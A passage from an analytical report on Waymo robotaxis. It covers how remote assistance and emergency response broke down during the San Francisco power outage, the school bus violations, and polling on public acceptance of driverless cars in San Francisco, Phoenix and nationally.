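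If no remote agent is free and the software won't proceed without an answer, the car waits where it is, which may be the middle of an intersection. If the car loses its data connection, Waymo designs it to keep driving until it finds a safe place to pull over. It can probably do this on an ordinary street but may not manage it in a traffic jam, so the design is compatible with Scott Moura's warning in Mass Transit about disabled cars.

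When a car can't continue, it enters a minimal risk condition, and Waymo sends its own roadside staff to collect it. They have to get through the same traffic. Police officers and firefighters can also drive the car once Waymo releases control. At every stage the car depends on a limited number of people, who can keep up as long as cars get into trouble one at a time.

### The San Francisco power cut

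The outage began with a fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local power company, and cut electricity to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was small and had not yet adapted it to a larger one.

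The times below come from two filings with the CPUC. Waymo (2026) answered a judge's questions about the outage. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency replied on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours. |
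| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew to reach the burning substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it. |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for an address near Seventh and Natoma Streets. A disabled Waymo car stops it on the way and delays it by 40 minutes. |
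| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters head for a fire off Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car blocks one of the fire crews. |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher trying to get that car moved is still on hold with Waymo. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and tells its cars to park or return to a depot. |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stuck robotaxis than at any other time that day. |

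Cars can face long waits for help when they send even slightly more questions than agents can answer. Suppose agents can answer 60 questions a minute. Hardly any car waits long if 55 questions arrive each minute, but if 70 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are in line and a new question takes five minutes to reach an agent. The waiting cars also get in the way of other cars, some of which then need help too. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and staff who treat each car as a separate case may have trouble working out which one to free first.

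Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Their 1,593 stops come to nearly two per car. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or first responders had to move the others. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, put the number of manual retrievals at 63 or more. (It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops.)

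Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted, but each lasted at least two minutes, for a total of at least 53 hours. Waymo objects that the count includes cars held up by ordinary congestion and cars that weren't in anyone's way, so the number blocking traffic was lower. The outage would have jammed traffic even without robotaxis, and the city's emergency department was telling people to stay home.

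The backlog doesn't explain everything, because the car at the substation was in the fire crew's way more than two and a half hours before requests piled up. Waymo's hotline for emergency crews also failed. City dispatchers called it 31 times that afternoon and evening, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo had six months' notice that the hotline could fail, because on June 8, 2025, dispatchers made five calls and got no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

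Some riders were stuck as well. One told Transport Topics that he tried to reach customer support for about three minutes, gave up and walked.

Philip Koopman called Waymo's trouble during the San Francisco power outage an operational management failure, according to Fortune (2025). That seems right, because the software mostly handled dark traffic signals correctly, while the people supporting it were overwhelmed. He also warned in a Reuters analysis, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), that "if this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem." The outage knocked out cellular service as well as signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and an earthquake could do the same across the whole city.

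Waymo apologized at a city hearing on March 2, 2026. By then, its staff could mark a region as blacked out so that cars there sent fewer queries about dark signals, and an alert went off when these queries suddenly increased. Waymo had also given its hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency. It told the CPUC that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address. San Francisco disagreed and asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with an operator's fleet.

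On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks in the Presidio, a large park in the north of San Francisco. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, and one drove over a lit firework with passengers aboard, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo's December fixes were mainly about dark signals, so they did not help cars that ran out of power in traffic. Two weeks later, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for robotaxi standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

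Waymo did better on November 18, when heavy rain flooded streets around the Bay Area. It had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet before pausing service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). One car still blocked the flooded corner of Oak and Cole Streets, and another broke down on Bayshore Boulevard. Stopping early kept the number of stranded cars small but left riders without the service for at least four hours.

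### Fire engines, ambulances and police

San Francisco's records give the best count of how often robotaxis get in the way. SFMTA found 42 separate incidents for the ten hours from 2 p.m. on the day of the outage, compared with six for the previous Saturday, using calls to the city and reports from fire officials and transit drivers. About a fifth of the 42 involved emergency services. In seven, a stalled Waymo car blocked a city bus or train, delaying one by 41 minutes.

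The true number was certainly higher, since city staff had more urgent things to do than write reports. First responders documented moving stalled robotaxis in at least four incidents that day, while Waymo knew of only two cars they had moved. Live in the Future reports that TechCrunch had counted at least six cases nationwide through March 2026 in which first responders took control of a Waymo car during an emergency. That count is probably far too low if San Francisco alone had about four incidents in an afternoon, although not all of those were emergencies.

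Firefighters go through several steps to move a stalled car. They first try hand signals. If the car doesn't respond, they talk to Waymo's staff through the car's outside speaker. If the staff can't move it, the firefighters ask for control and drive the car away themselves. Nicole Jones, an assistant chief of the San Francisco police, told federal regulators that officers were frustrated at having to put their heads inside the cars to speak to remote staff, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*.

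Federal regulators now treat driverless cars' interference with first responders as a national problem. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to driverless car developers about what the agency called "a clear pattern" of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to recognize cones and flashing lights. Morrison called this "unacceptable" and wanted solutions by the end of July, according to KJZZ (2026), the public radio station in Phoenix. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that a member of Congress proposed federal standards later that month to keep robotaxis out of emergency crews' way.

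The evidence from Phoenix is mostly single cases. In June 2024 a police officer pulled over a Waymo car that had driven into the oncoming lane. Waymo blamed inconsistent construction signs. The officer could talk only to a remote employee and wrote no ticket. In January 2026 a rider got out of a Waymo car that had stopped on light rail tracks in the south of the city as a train approached. These cases don't show whether such failures are rarer in Phoenix than in San Francisco. California requires operators to report long stoppages, but Arizona does not.

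### Stopped school buses

State laws generally require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta was filmed passing one, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the next month, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. Most of the later cases come from Austin, where the school district's buses carry cameras that film passing cars. School Bus Fleet reports that the district had reported at least 19 cases by the time Waymo issued a software update.

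Waymo told NHTSA on December 10 that it was recalling 3,067 cars to install the update. The recall covered every car with the fifth generation of its driving system, including those in Phoenix and San Francisco. The violations continued, and by mid-January the Austin district had counted about two dozen, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Talk1370 reported another on March 25. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation in January.

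On January 12 an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. Its software then sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No," and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

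Robotaxi companies assure regulators that their software will reject dangerous advice from remote agents. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that this case casts doubt on that assurance. The report is right, because when the software needs a person to tell it whether a bus is a school bus, it has little basis for rejecting the answer. It can reject a suggested path that leads into a cyclist it has already detected, but it can't catch an agent's mistake about something it couldn't identify itself.

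The report also discusses whether the agent lacked an American driver's license or saw an outdated picture. Neither seems likely, since the agent was in Michigan and a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered while the car was standing still.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and the NTSB doesn't describe any of them as automated. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He may be right, but Waymo would need to compare violations per mile to show it. Austin's bus cameras record both kinds of driver, so the district's footage could supply the violation counts but not the mileage. Koopman complains in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall didn't fully solve the problem.

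### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). China long required about one for every three, according to Human Progress, but has since relaxed the rule. About half of Waymo's agents work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan. The staff who handle collisions, talk to police and arrange towing are all in the United States.

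Waymo's remote agents can drive a car only in a limited way: a specially trained employee can use a tool to move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Zoox's staff only give advice, and all of them are in the United States.

Markey's office objects to overseas staff because they hold Philippine driver's licenses and their connection is slower. The typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from American centers. A car at 25 mph travels about nine feet in 250 milliseconds, but the delay matters much less for advice that takes an agent several seconds to give than it would if the agent were driving. The concern about licenses is more reasonable, although Waymo trains the overseas agents in local road rules and retests all its agents every six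 months. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audited the program in 2025 and found that it followed industry guidelines.

Remote staffing looks like more of a limit on growth in emergencies than on ordinary days. By November 2026 Waymo's fleet had grown to about 4,500 cars, which would need 105 agents at the February ratio, and Waymo says its cars now request help less often per mile. If all 829 cars in the blackout had requested help at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents would have needed about six minutes to reach the last car. Answering every car at once would take twelve times the staff, nearly all of them idle on a normal day. It is cheaper to reduce the number of requests or take cars off the road sooner. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and cuts the number of available cars if necessary.

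Crash counts do not show how often the cars need remote help, and all seven companies refused to give Markey that figure. On March 31 he asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and appended his findings to the letter (Markey, 2026). Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a raw count would mislead because its software settles most requests itself. It could address this by counting the requests its software settles separately from the rest and publishing both counts. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo also declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published the number of each two weeks earlier.

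### When stopping is the wrong thing to do

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Stopping Fails* that the idea of a minimal risk condition is part of the problem. Engineers adopted it because a stopped car is unlikely to hit anything, but it assumes that everyone else can get around the car. When the car stops in front of a fire station or an ambulance, they can't, and the risk shifts to people who have nothing to do with the trip.

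They collected eleven incidents from news reports, hearings and official documents, and sorted them by whether the car had failed to perceive the situation, plan for it or carry out the right maneuver. In one, a Waymo car stopped in the road and held up an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. They propose that cars should be able to:

- recognize police officers, firefighters and road workers, and follow their gestures;
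- understand spoken instructions such as "pull over at the curb";
- estimate how sure they are that an instruction is genuine, safe and lawful before obeying it;
- read official data on closed lanes instead of relying on cameras alone;
- accept more direct help from remote staff, possibly including remote driving.

One gesture-recognition system read traffic officers' signals correctly almost 97 percent of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but only under controlled conditions. Smoke, rain and crowds would make the signals harder to read. Waymo's cars already respond to some police gestures, but not reliably enough to avoid the November 2026 recall over hand-directed traffic. Cars that obey gestures could also obey someone posing as a traffic officer.

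Eleven hand-picked cases can't show how often stopping does harm, and not all of them fit the argument. One involves a food delivery robot. Another is the Cruise crash of October 2023, in which the car did its extra damage by pulling over after it had stopped, though Tandon and colleagues present it as a sudden stop that made things worse. Having cars move out of the way instead of stopping would not solve the problem, because a car has to know what is around and under it before either choice is safe.

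### Do these failures grow with the fleet?

Some failures will probably increase only in proportion to the fleet, or more slowly as the software improves. If each car stalls at random at a fixed rate per mile, doubling the miles doubles the stalls. Other failures grow faster, because doubling the number of cars in a district creates about four times as many pairs that could block each other. An outage or a flood also affects every car in the area at once, and remote staff and tow crews can handle only so many at a time. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, and Koopman both want operators to need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. This is sensible because California's approvals now depend on a company's territory and very little on how many cars it runs there.

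Regulators would first need to measure stalled cars, which crash reports don't do. The CPUC already has a usable definition. Since a 2024 decision, it has counted a "stoppage event" whenever a car stops for 120 seconds or more and can't proceed without outside help. Operators report these events every quarter, and Waymo treats its reports as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first withheld its outage figures too. It released them three weeks later as a one-time exception.

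San Francisco wants the number, length and location of all such stops made public. Waymo fairly objects that nobody can tell whether a car really needed help without reviewing each stop. There is also no benchmark from human drivers. Regulators could still compare operators with each other, or the same operator from year to year, starting with stops that blocked a traffic lane or an emergency vehicle.

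Quarterly averages would hide the worst days. The 1,593 stops on December 20 come to fewer than 18 a day when spread over three months, which might look tolerable in a city with about 1,000 robotaxis. A regulator would learn more from each operator's worst day in the quarter and its longest waits for a remote agent and on the emergency hotline.

Regulators could also test an operator before anything goes wrong. A law paper described in Smart Cities Dive proposes requiring robotaxi companies to take part in emergency simulations, and San Francisco has asked for joint exercises, some on real streets. In an exercise, officials could turn off the traffic signals in one district, cut the data connection to a hundred cars and time how long Waymo takes to clear a route for a fire engine.

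## Do residents and riders accept the cars, and does living with them change minds?

San Francisco voters went from narrowly opposing robotaxis in 2023 to supporting them by more than two to one in 2025. Most Americans still don't want to ride in one. People who have ridden are far more comfortable with the cars than people who haven't, but riding may not have changed their minds, because people who already like the idea tend to ride first.

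### Four kinds of acceptance

Pollsters get different answers depending on whether they ask about willingness to ride in robotaxis, trust in their safety, tolerance of them on one's own street, or support for the service. For example, someone can enjoy riding in a robotaxi but object to empty ones circling her block, or never want to ride in one but see no reason to ban them. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) covers all four topics in one survey of 1,112 adult citizens from May 1 to 5, 2026.

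| Kind of acceptance | What YouGov asked | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to ride | Would you want to ride in a driverless car? | 36%, including 4% who already had | 55% |
| Trust in safety | Which is safer to ride in now, a driverless car or one driven by an average person? | 7% driverless | 65% average person |
| Tolerance on the street | How safe would you feel as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars? | 27% safe | 62% unsafe |
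| Support for the service | Should driverless taxis be allowed in your city or town? | 31% | 51% |

Five times as many people were willing to ride in a driverless car as thought one was safer than an average driver, so people evidently don't have to believe in the safety record to get in. The tolerance question is a weak measure, because a pedestrian can feel safe and still resent the noise or the blocked lane. The last question was whether to allow robotaxis at all. Phoenix and San Francisco already have them, so it is more relevant there whether the service should grow, which YouGov didn't ask.

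Even estimates of how many people have ridden in a driverless car depend on the wording of the question. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults "Do you ever ride in a driverless car," and 5 percent answered yes (Pew Research Center, 2026). Someone who had tried it once on vacation might have answered no. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) found that 7 percent of 8,567 adults surveyed in February and March had ever ridden in one. Gallup's figure from October 2025 was about 10 percent, as UPI reported. Some people may also be counting cars that only assist a driver. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) found that only 58 percent of consumers could correctly identify full automation.

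### National opinion has barely moved

In three large surveys from early 2026, about a quarter of Americans said they would be comfortable in a driverless car. Pew found that 23 percent would be at least somewhat comfortable and 71 percent not too or not at all comfortable (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Batur and Pendyala found that 25 percent would be comfortable riding alone and 22 percent walking or biking near one. JD Power found that fewer than one in four would be comfortable riding.

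Slightly more than half of Americans say they would never ride in a robotaxi or are unlikely to. In July 2025, 56 percent of 1,542 adults gave one of those answers, according to Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025). In a later survey by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, 53 percent said they would never ride in one, according to CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem*. Denver voters gave similar answers just before Waymo began admitting riders there. Among those who had never ridden in one, 58 percent thought they were unlikely to and 32 percent thought they probably would, according to Axios' *Poll* (2026).

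AAA, the motorists' association, has the longest polling record. In late 2017, a year before Waymo launched its ride-hailing service, 63 percent of the drivers it surveyed were afraid to ride in a self-driving car (Hawkins, *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*). The share was 61 percent in January 2025, down from 66 percent a year earlier (F&I and Showroom, *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*, 2025). The 2025 survey had a margin of error of 4.4 points (Kelley Blue Book, *Survey*), so the latest drop could be chance.

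Other repeated surveys show flat or falling confidence in driverless cars. JD Power's confidence index, which combines comfort with interest in buying, was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. Gallup found that 18 percent of Americans considered driverless cars the safest option in 2018 and 13 percent did in 2025, although more people now expect the cars to be common within five years. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with robotaxis fell over those six years, while comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose.

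Recent polling is encouraging for the industry. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, the share of people who expected the cars to have a positive effect on road safety rose from 19 percent in September 2025 to 28 percent in May 2026, while the share who expected a negative effect fell from 39 to 32 percent. That shift is probably too large to be sampling error, but two surveys are too few to establish a trend.

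Only 19 percent of YouGov's respondents thought driverless taxis were available in their own city or town. The national polls therefore mostly measure reactions to the news, and sometimes to Tesla's driver-assistance software, so they are a poor guide to how residents feel after two years of living with Waymo cars.

### San Francisco has changed its mind, and Phoenix is hard to read

GrowSF, a San Francisco political group that favors robotaxis, published the best evidence on residents. It asked voters whether they supported "allowing fully autonomous, driverless vehicles to operate on San Francisco roads" and carry passengers. In September 2023, 44 percent supported this and 51 percent opposed it. By July 2025, support had risen to 67 percent and opposition had fallen to 29 percent, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). The share strongly opposed fell from 35 to 16 percent.

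The polling firm FM3 interviewed 802 voters for the second survey, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, so chance can't explain a 23-point rise. The question's wording is also fairly neutral for an advocacy group's poll. The first survey's timing is a bigger problem, because it came a month after the state's vote on paid rides and the traffic jams that Cruise's stalled cars caused the next day. Some of the later rise may reflect relief that Cruise had gone. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes part of the earlier skepticism to incidents involving Cruise.

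In a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42 percent called self-driving cars a good thing, 18 percent reacted negatively and 39 percent had mixed feelings, according to the article that Mass Transit republished. The favorable share was much lower than in FM3's poll, where voters had to choose a side, but among voters who took a side, 70 percent were favorable in both polls. The comparison is crude, since people with mixed feelings might not split the same way, but it suggests that opinion held up through the power cut of December 2025. The Chronicle's poll came before the gridlock of July 4 and the freeway order, so it can't show how San Franciscans reacted to them.

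Opinion varied widely with political views. Among moderates, 54 percent were favorable and 10 percent against, while among progressives, 25 percent were favorable and 30 percent against.

The rise in support in San Francisco is the strongest evidence that living with the cars changes minds. FM3 polled voters in general, not just people who had chosen to ride. National opinion hardly moved over the same two years, so the cause was probably local. Voters may have changed their minds because they rode in the cars, saw them every day, or saw a better operator replace a bad one, but the polls can't separate these causes.

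Phoenix has had the cars for longer, but there is no comparable series of polls there. In one of Waymo's own surveys of residents, nearly three in four supported self-driving cars on local roads. However, Waymo explained that everyone counted in the results described themselves as informed about the technology and favorable toward it, so the result is weak evidence of what residents in general think. Waymo's 2022 survey found that over half of respondents would ride without a driver. Axios Phoenix reported that Arizona politicians of both parties have promoted the state as friendly to self-driving car companies, though that shows what politicians want to be associated with more than what their voters think.

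In a 2023 JD Power survey of 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco, 27 percent of those who had never ridden in a robotaxi were comfortable sharing the road with one, according to Autobody News' *Most People Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community*. The published figure combines the two cities, so it doesn't show which one accepts the cars more.

### Why riders' enthusiasm proves less than it seems

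People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one than people who haven't. In Pew's survey, 40 percent of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 percent of non-riders. Batur and Pendyala, who also counted people who were somewhat comfortable, found 72 percent of riders and 21 percent of non-riders were comfortable. They call experience the strongest predictor of comfort, ahead of age, education and income.

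Riders may be more comfortable with the cars than non-riders because comfortable people are more likely to ride, not because riding changes their minds. Suppose that 250 people in a town of 1,000 adults would be comfortable riding alone and 750 would not. Fifty of the comfortable people take a ride, as do 20 of the others, perhaps because a friend ordered the car, and nobody changes their mind. Then 50 of the 70 riders are comfortable, or 71 percent, compared with 200 of the 930 non-riders, or 22 percent. These percentages are almost the same as Batur and Pendyala's, as is the 7 percent of adults who had ridden.

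So the gap is compatible with rides having no effect or a large one. Riders differ from other people in ways that rides didn't cause. In the same survey, 10 percent of men and 4 percent of women had taken a ride, as had 18 percent of people with graduate degrees and 1 percent of people over 64.

Non-riders who live near robotaxis are a somewhat better test of whether living with the cars changes minds. In 2024 JD Power found that 76 percent of riders were confident in the technology, compared with 34 percent of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20 percent of non-riders nationally (ITS Digest's *Most Consumers Have Positive Experience with Robotaxis*). The tendency of enthusiasts to ride first can't explain the gap between the two groups of non-riders, since it should, if anything, leave the remaining non-riders in robotaxi cities more doubtful. But the gap may reflect where operators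 chose to launch. Waymo started in the West, where 39 percent of people in YouGov's survey were enthusiastic about driverless cars, compared with 25 percent in the Northeast.

Researchers can also ask people how their views have changed. In JD Power's 2023 study, 47 percent of riders reported gaining trust during a ride, 51 percent kept the high level they already had and 2 percent lost trust, according to AutoInformed. In *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey from Wuhan, China, more than 76 percent of respondents said that seeing more people use robotaxis increased their own trust. But people don't remember their past opinions very well, and someone who has just enjoyed a ride may exaggerate how nervous she was before it.

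Few studies avoid the memory problem by questioning the same people before and after they experience the cars. *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) followed 31 drivers through their first contact with an automated car in real traffic. Their average trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12, and mistrust fell from 2.55 to 2.03. The change in trust was larger than the typical difference between participants, which is a strong effect. But these drivers could take back the wheel, so the result may not apply to robotaxi passengers, who cannot take over the driving.

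The closest thing to a test in either city was a trial around Phoenix between September 2019 and March 2020. Valley Metro, the regional transit agency, added Waymo cars to RideChoice, which subsidizes taxi trips for older people and people with disabilities. Stopher, Magassy and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of the Valley Metro–Waymo Automated Vehicle RideChoice Mobility on Demand*, surveyed users before, during and after the trial. Participants felt safe, rated the Waymo trips better than the usual RideChoice options on waiting time, travel time, convenience and comfort, and made trips they wouldn't otherwise have made. They also expected to be comfortable riding without an operator in the car.

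They had not tried that, however, because a specialist sat in the driver's seat on every trip (Waymo, 2021). The participants were also volunteers, and the team paid incentives only to those who took at least one Waymo ride a week and completed every survey, according to TOMNET's *Valley Metro*. Anyone who disliked the first ride had a reason to drop out, or to keep riding for the money. The trial does count against the idea that only the young and well paid can get used to the cars, since more than half of the participants were over 50.

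A convincing test of whether riding changes minds would be to assign rides by lottery and then survey both winners and losers. Waymo could do this cheaply by drawing names at random from its interest lists in new cities and comparing the people it admitted with those still waiting. That would measure the effect only on people curious enough to sign up. Testing whether a ride persuades reluctant people would require paying some of them to take one.

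### What riders pay for

People take hundreds of thousands of robotaxi trips a week, which is stronger evidence than any survey that many want the service. Riders are still a small minority, though. LABarometer, a University of Southern California survey, found that 5 percent of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had used an autonomous ride service in the past year, while 28 percent had used Uber or Lyft.

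Many people who take up Waymo were already heavy users of ride-hailing. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) draws on emailed receipts from Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix. The 268 Uber customers who first tried Waymo in the second half of 2025 had averaged 18.6 Uber trips in the first half of that year, 72 percent more than customers who never tried it. A year later, the adopters' Uber trips had fallen 13.8 percent, but the other customers' had fallen almost as much, 13.2 percent. The adopters' total trips across Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose from 22.8 to 25.3.

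Those figures allow a rough estimate of repeat use. The adopters took about 16 Uber trips in the first half of 2026, which leaves about nine on Lyft and Waymo combined. They had taken about four on Lyft a year earlier. If their Lyft use didn't change, they averaged around five Waymo trips in six months, or a little less than one a month. They kept using Waymo after the novelty wore off, but it didn't replace Uber. Most of the Waymo trips seem to have been extra, or to have replaced something other than ride-hailing, such as a bus or their own car.

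Riders generally paid more for Waymo than for Uber or Lyft. Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, collected quotes in San Francisco in spring 2025 and found averages of $20.43 for Waymo, $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. By the end of that year, the gap with Uber had narrowed to about 13 percent. Tips also close some of the gap, since a passenger who tips 20 percent on the average Uber fare from that spring pays $18.70. YouGov's respondents chose not having to tip most often as an advantage of driverless taxis (45 percent), followed by availability at all hours (40 percent) and having no social interaction (34 percent). Only 17 percent chose fewer accidents.

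Supporters in San Francisco put more weight on safety. When GrowSF's poll asked them for reasons in their own words, 30 percent said the cars were safer than human driving and 16 percent said they were safer than ride-shares. The second answer may partly reflect concern about how drivers treat passengers. LABarometer asked Los Angeles County residents about crashes and crime separately. Only 9 percent rated autonomous cars safe from accidents, the lowest share for any kind of transport. But 21 percent of women thought them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13 percent for Uber and Lyft. Men rated the two about equally on harassment and crime.

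Riders in driverless cars can still face threats from people outside. In 2024 two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo car and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. The men blocked the car, so it stayed where it was, though a human driver might have found a way to leave.

The public's general impression of Waymo declined in 2026, while the share who would consider using it grew faster, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*.

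### Rocks, fire and a cat

Hostility toward the cars began in the Phoenix suburbs while safety drivers were still behind the wheel. Police in Chandler recorded at least 21 cases of people harassing Waymo's vans over about two years up to late 2018. People threw rocks at the vans, slashed a tire, and in several cases tried to force the vans off the road. In August 2018 a man standing in his driveway pointed a revolver at a passing van and its safety driver. He told police he hated the cars and mentioned that one of Uber's had killed someone. Another resident, whom police warned to leave the vans alone, said one had nearly hit his young son.

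Protests in San Francisco were more playful at first. In 2023 activists discovered that a traffic cone on the hood would immobilize a car, and they spread the trick online. On February 10, 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in Chinatown, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo car, smashed its windows and painted it, and someone threw in a firework that burned it out. Nobody was hurt. Later that year Waymo sued two people it accused of damaging its cars in the city, one of them by slashing tires. In June 2025 people burned several Waymo cars in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids.

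Some of the resentment has had ordinary causes, such as noise. In the summer of 2024, Waymo cars returning to a San Francisco parking lot at four in the morning honked at each other as they maneuvered. The neighbors hadn't agreed to live beside a depot, and they had no driver to complain to. The honking continued night after night until Waymo changed the software.

On the night of October 27, 2025, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a cat who lived at a corner store on 16th Street in the Mission District. Waymo said he darted under the car as it pulled away. Surveillance video published weeks later showed that KitKat had been in front of the stopped car for several seconds before going underneath, and that a bystander was crouching beside it, apparently trying to coax him out, when it drove off. Neighbors built a shrine outside the store. A city supervisor held a rally for local control of robotaxis,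 which GrowSF described as backed by the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers.

Surveys of motives cover the general public, so they can't explain why a particular person attacks a robotaxi. Police records from Chandler are more direct evidence, but they cover only a handful of people. It isn't clear that the crowd in Chinatown had any view about robotaxis, since an empty car in the middle of a street party is easy to wreck.

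Job losses are the public's most common concern apart from safety. Researchers at the University of California San Diego analyzed Pew's 2021 survey of 4,631 adults and found that about 85 percent expected driverless cars to cost jobs. About 46 percent thought the cars would widen the gap between rich and poor, and 6 percent thought they would narrow it (KPBS 2026). In YouGov's 2026 survey, job losses tied with technical malfunctions as the most commonly cited disadvantage, at 59 percent each.

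Surveillance seems to matter less. Robotaxis film the streets they drive on, and police have obtained footage from them, but only 15 percent of YouGov's respondents named less privacy as a disadvantage. YouGov asked about riding in a driverless taxi, so the question may have missed people who object to the cars filming their homes. In San Francisco, people raise concerns about privacy as well as jobs and poor driving, according to Axios San Francisco (2026).

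Distrust of large companies is hard to separate from other objections to the cars. Kucera (2026), in *Op-Ed*, objects that one of the world's most valuable companies uses curbs that residents pay for and pays nothing itself. Jeffrey Tumlin, former head of San Francisco's transportation agency, told the Chronicle that the cars add to traffic because they drive around empty part of the time. Someone could accept all of Waymo's safety data and still make either complaint.

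### Why one death can outweigh a crash rate

Fear of self-driving cars can rise quickly. In AAA's surveys, the share of drivers afraid to ride in one had gone from 63 percent to 73 percent within months of Uber's fatal crash in Tempe in March 2018 and another involving a car on automation, as Hawkins reported. The share had fallen to 55 percent by 2022, according to Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*, and then jumped to 68 percent in a single year, although no crash rate changed that much in that time.

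Psychologists explain this reaction with an idea Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed in the 1970s, that people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. KitKat, the cat killed by a robotaxi, had a name, a photograph and a shrine, while nobody can identify the people who would have been hurt in the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars are estimated to have avoided. Human drivers also kill many cats, but those deaths rarely prompt rallies. In a YouGov poll, 34 percent of respondents expected widespread driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries and 21 percent expected them to reduce both, which is hard to reconcile with the crash record in either city.

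Still, the reaction reflects more than a misjudgment of risk. The man in Chandler who worried about his son had not agreed to take part in a road test. When a human driver kills a pet, she can apologize or be ashamed, and the neighbors know whom to blame. And because the cars share their software, one robotaxi's mistake is better evidence about the others than one person's mistake is about other drivers.

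The surveys suggest that people care about public oversight separately from the risk. Three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents thought communities should have a say in how transport uses artificial intelligence. Riders trusted the technology much more than non-riders did, but were just as likely to think this. In YouGov's survey, 71 percent wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 6 percent wanted less. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who works with JD Power on its index, argues that the industry needs published performance data and clear accountability as well as better engineering.

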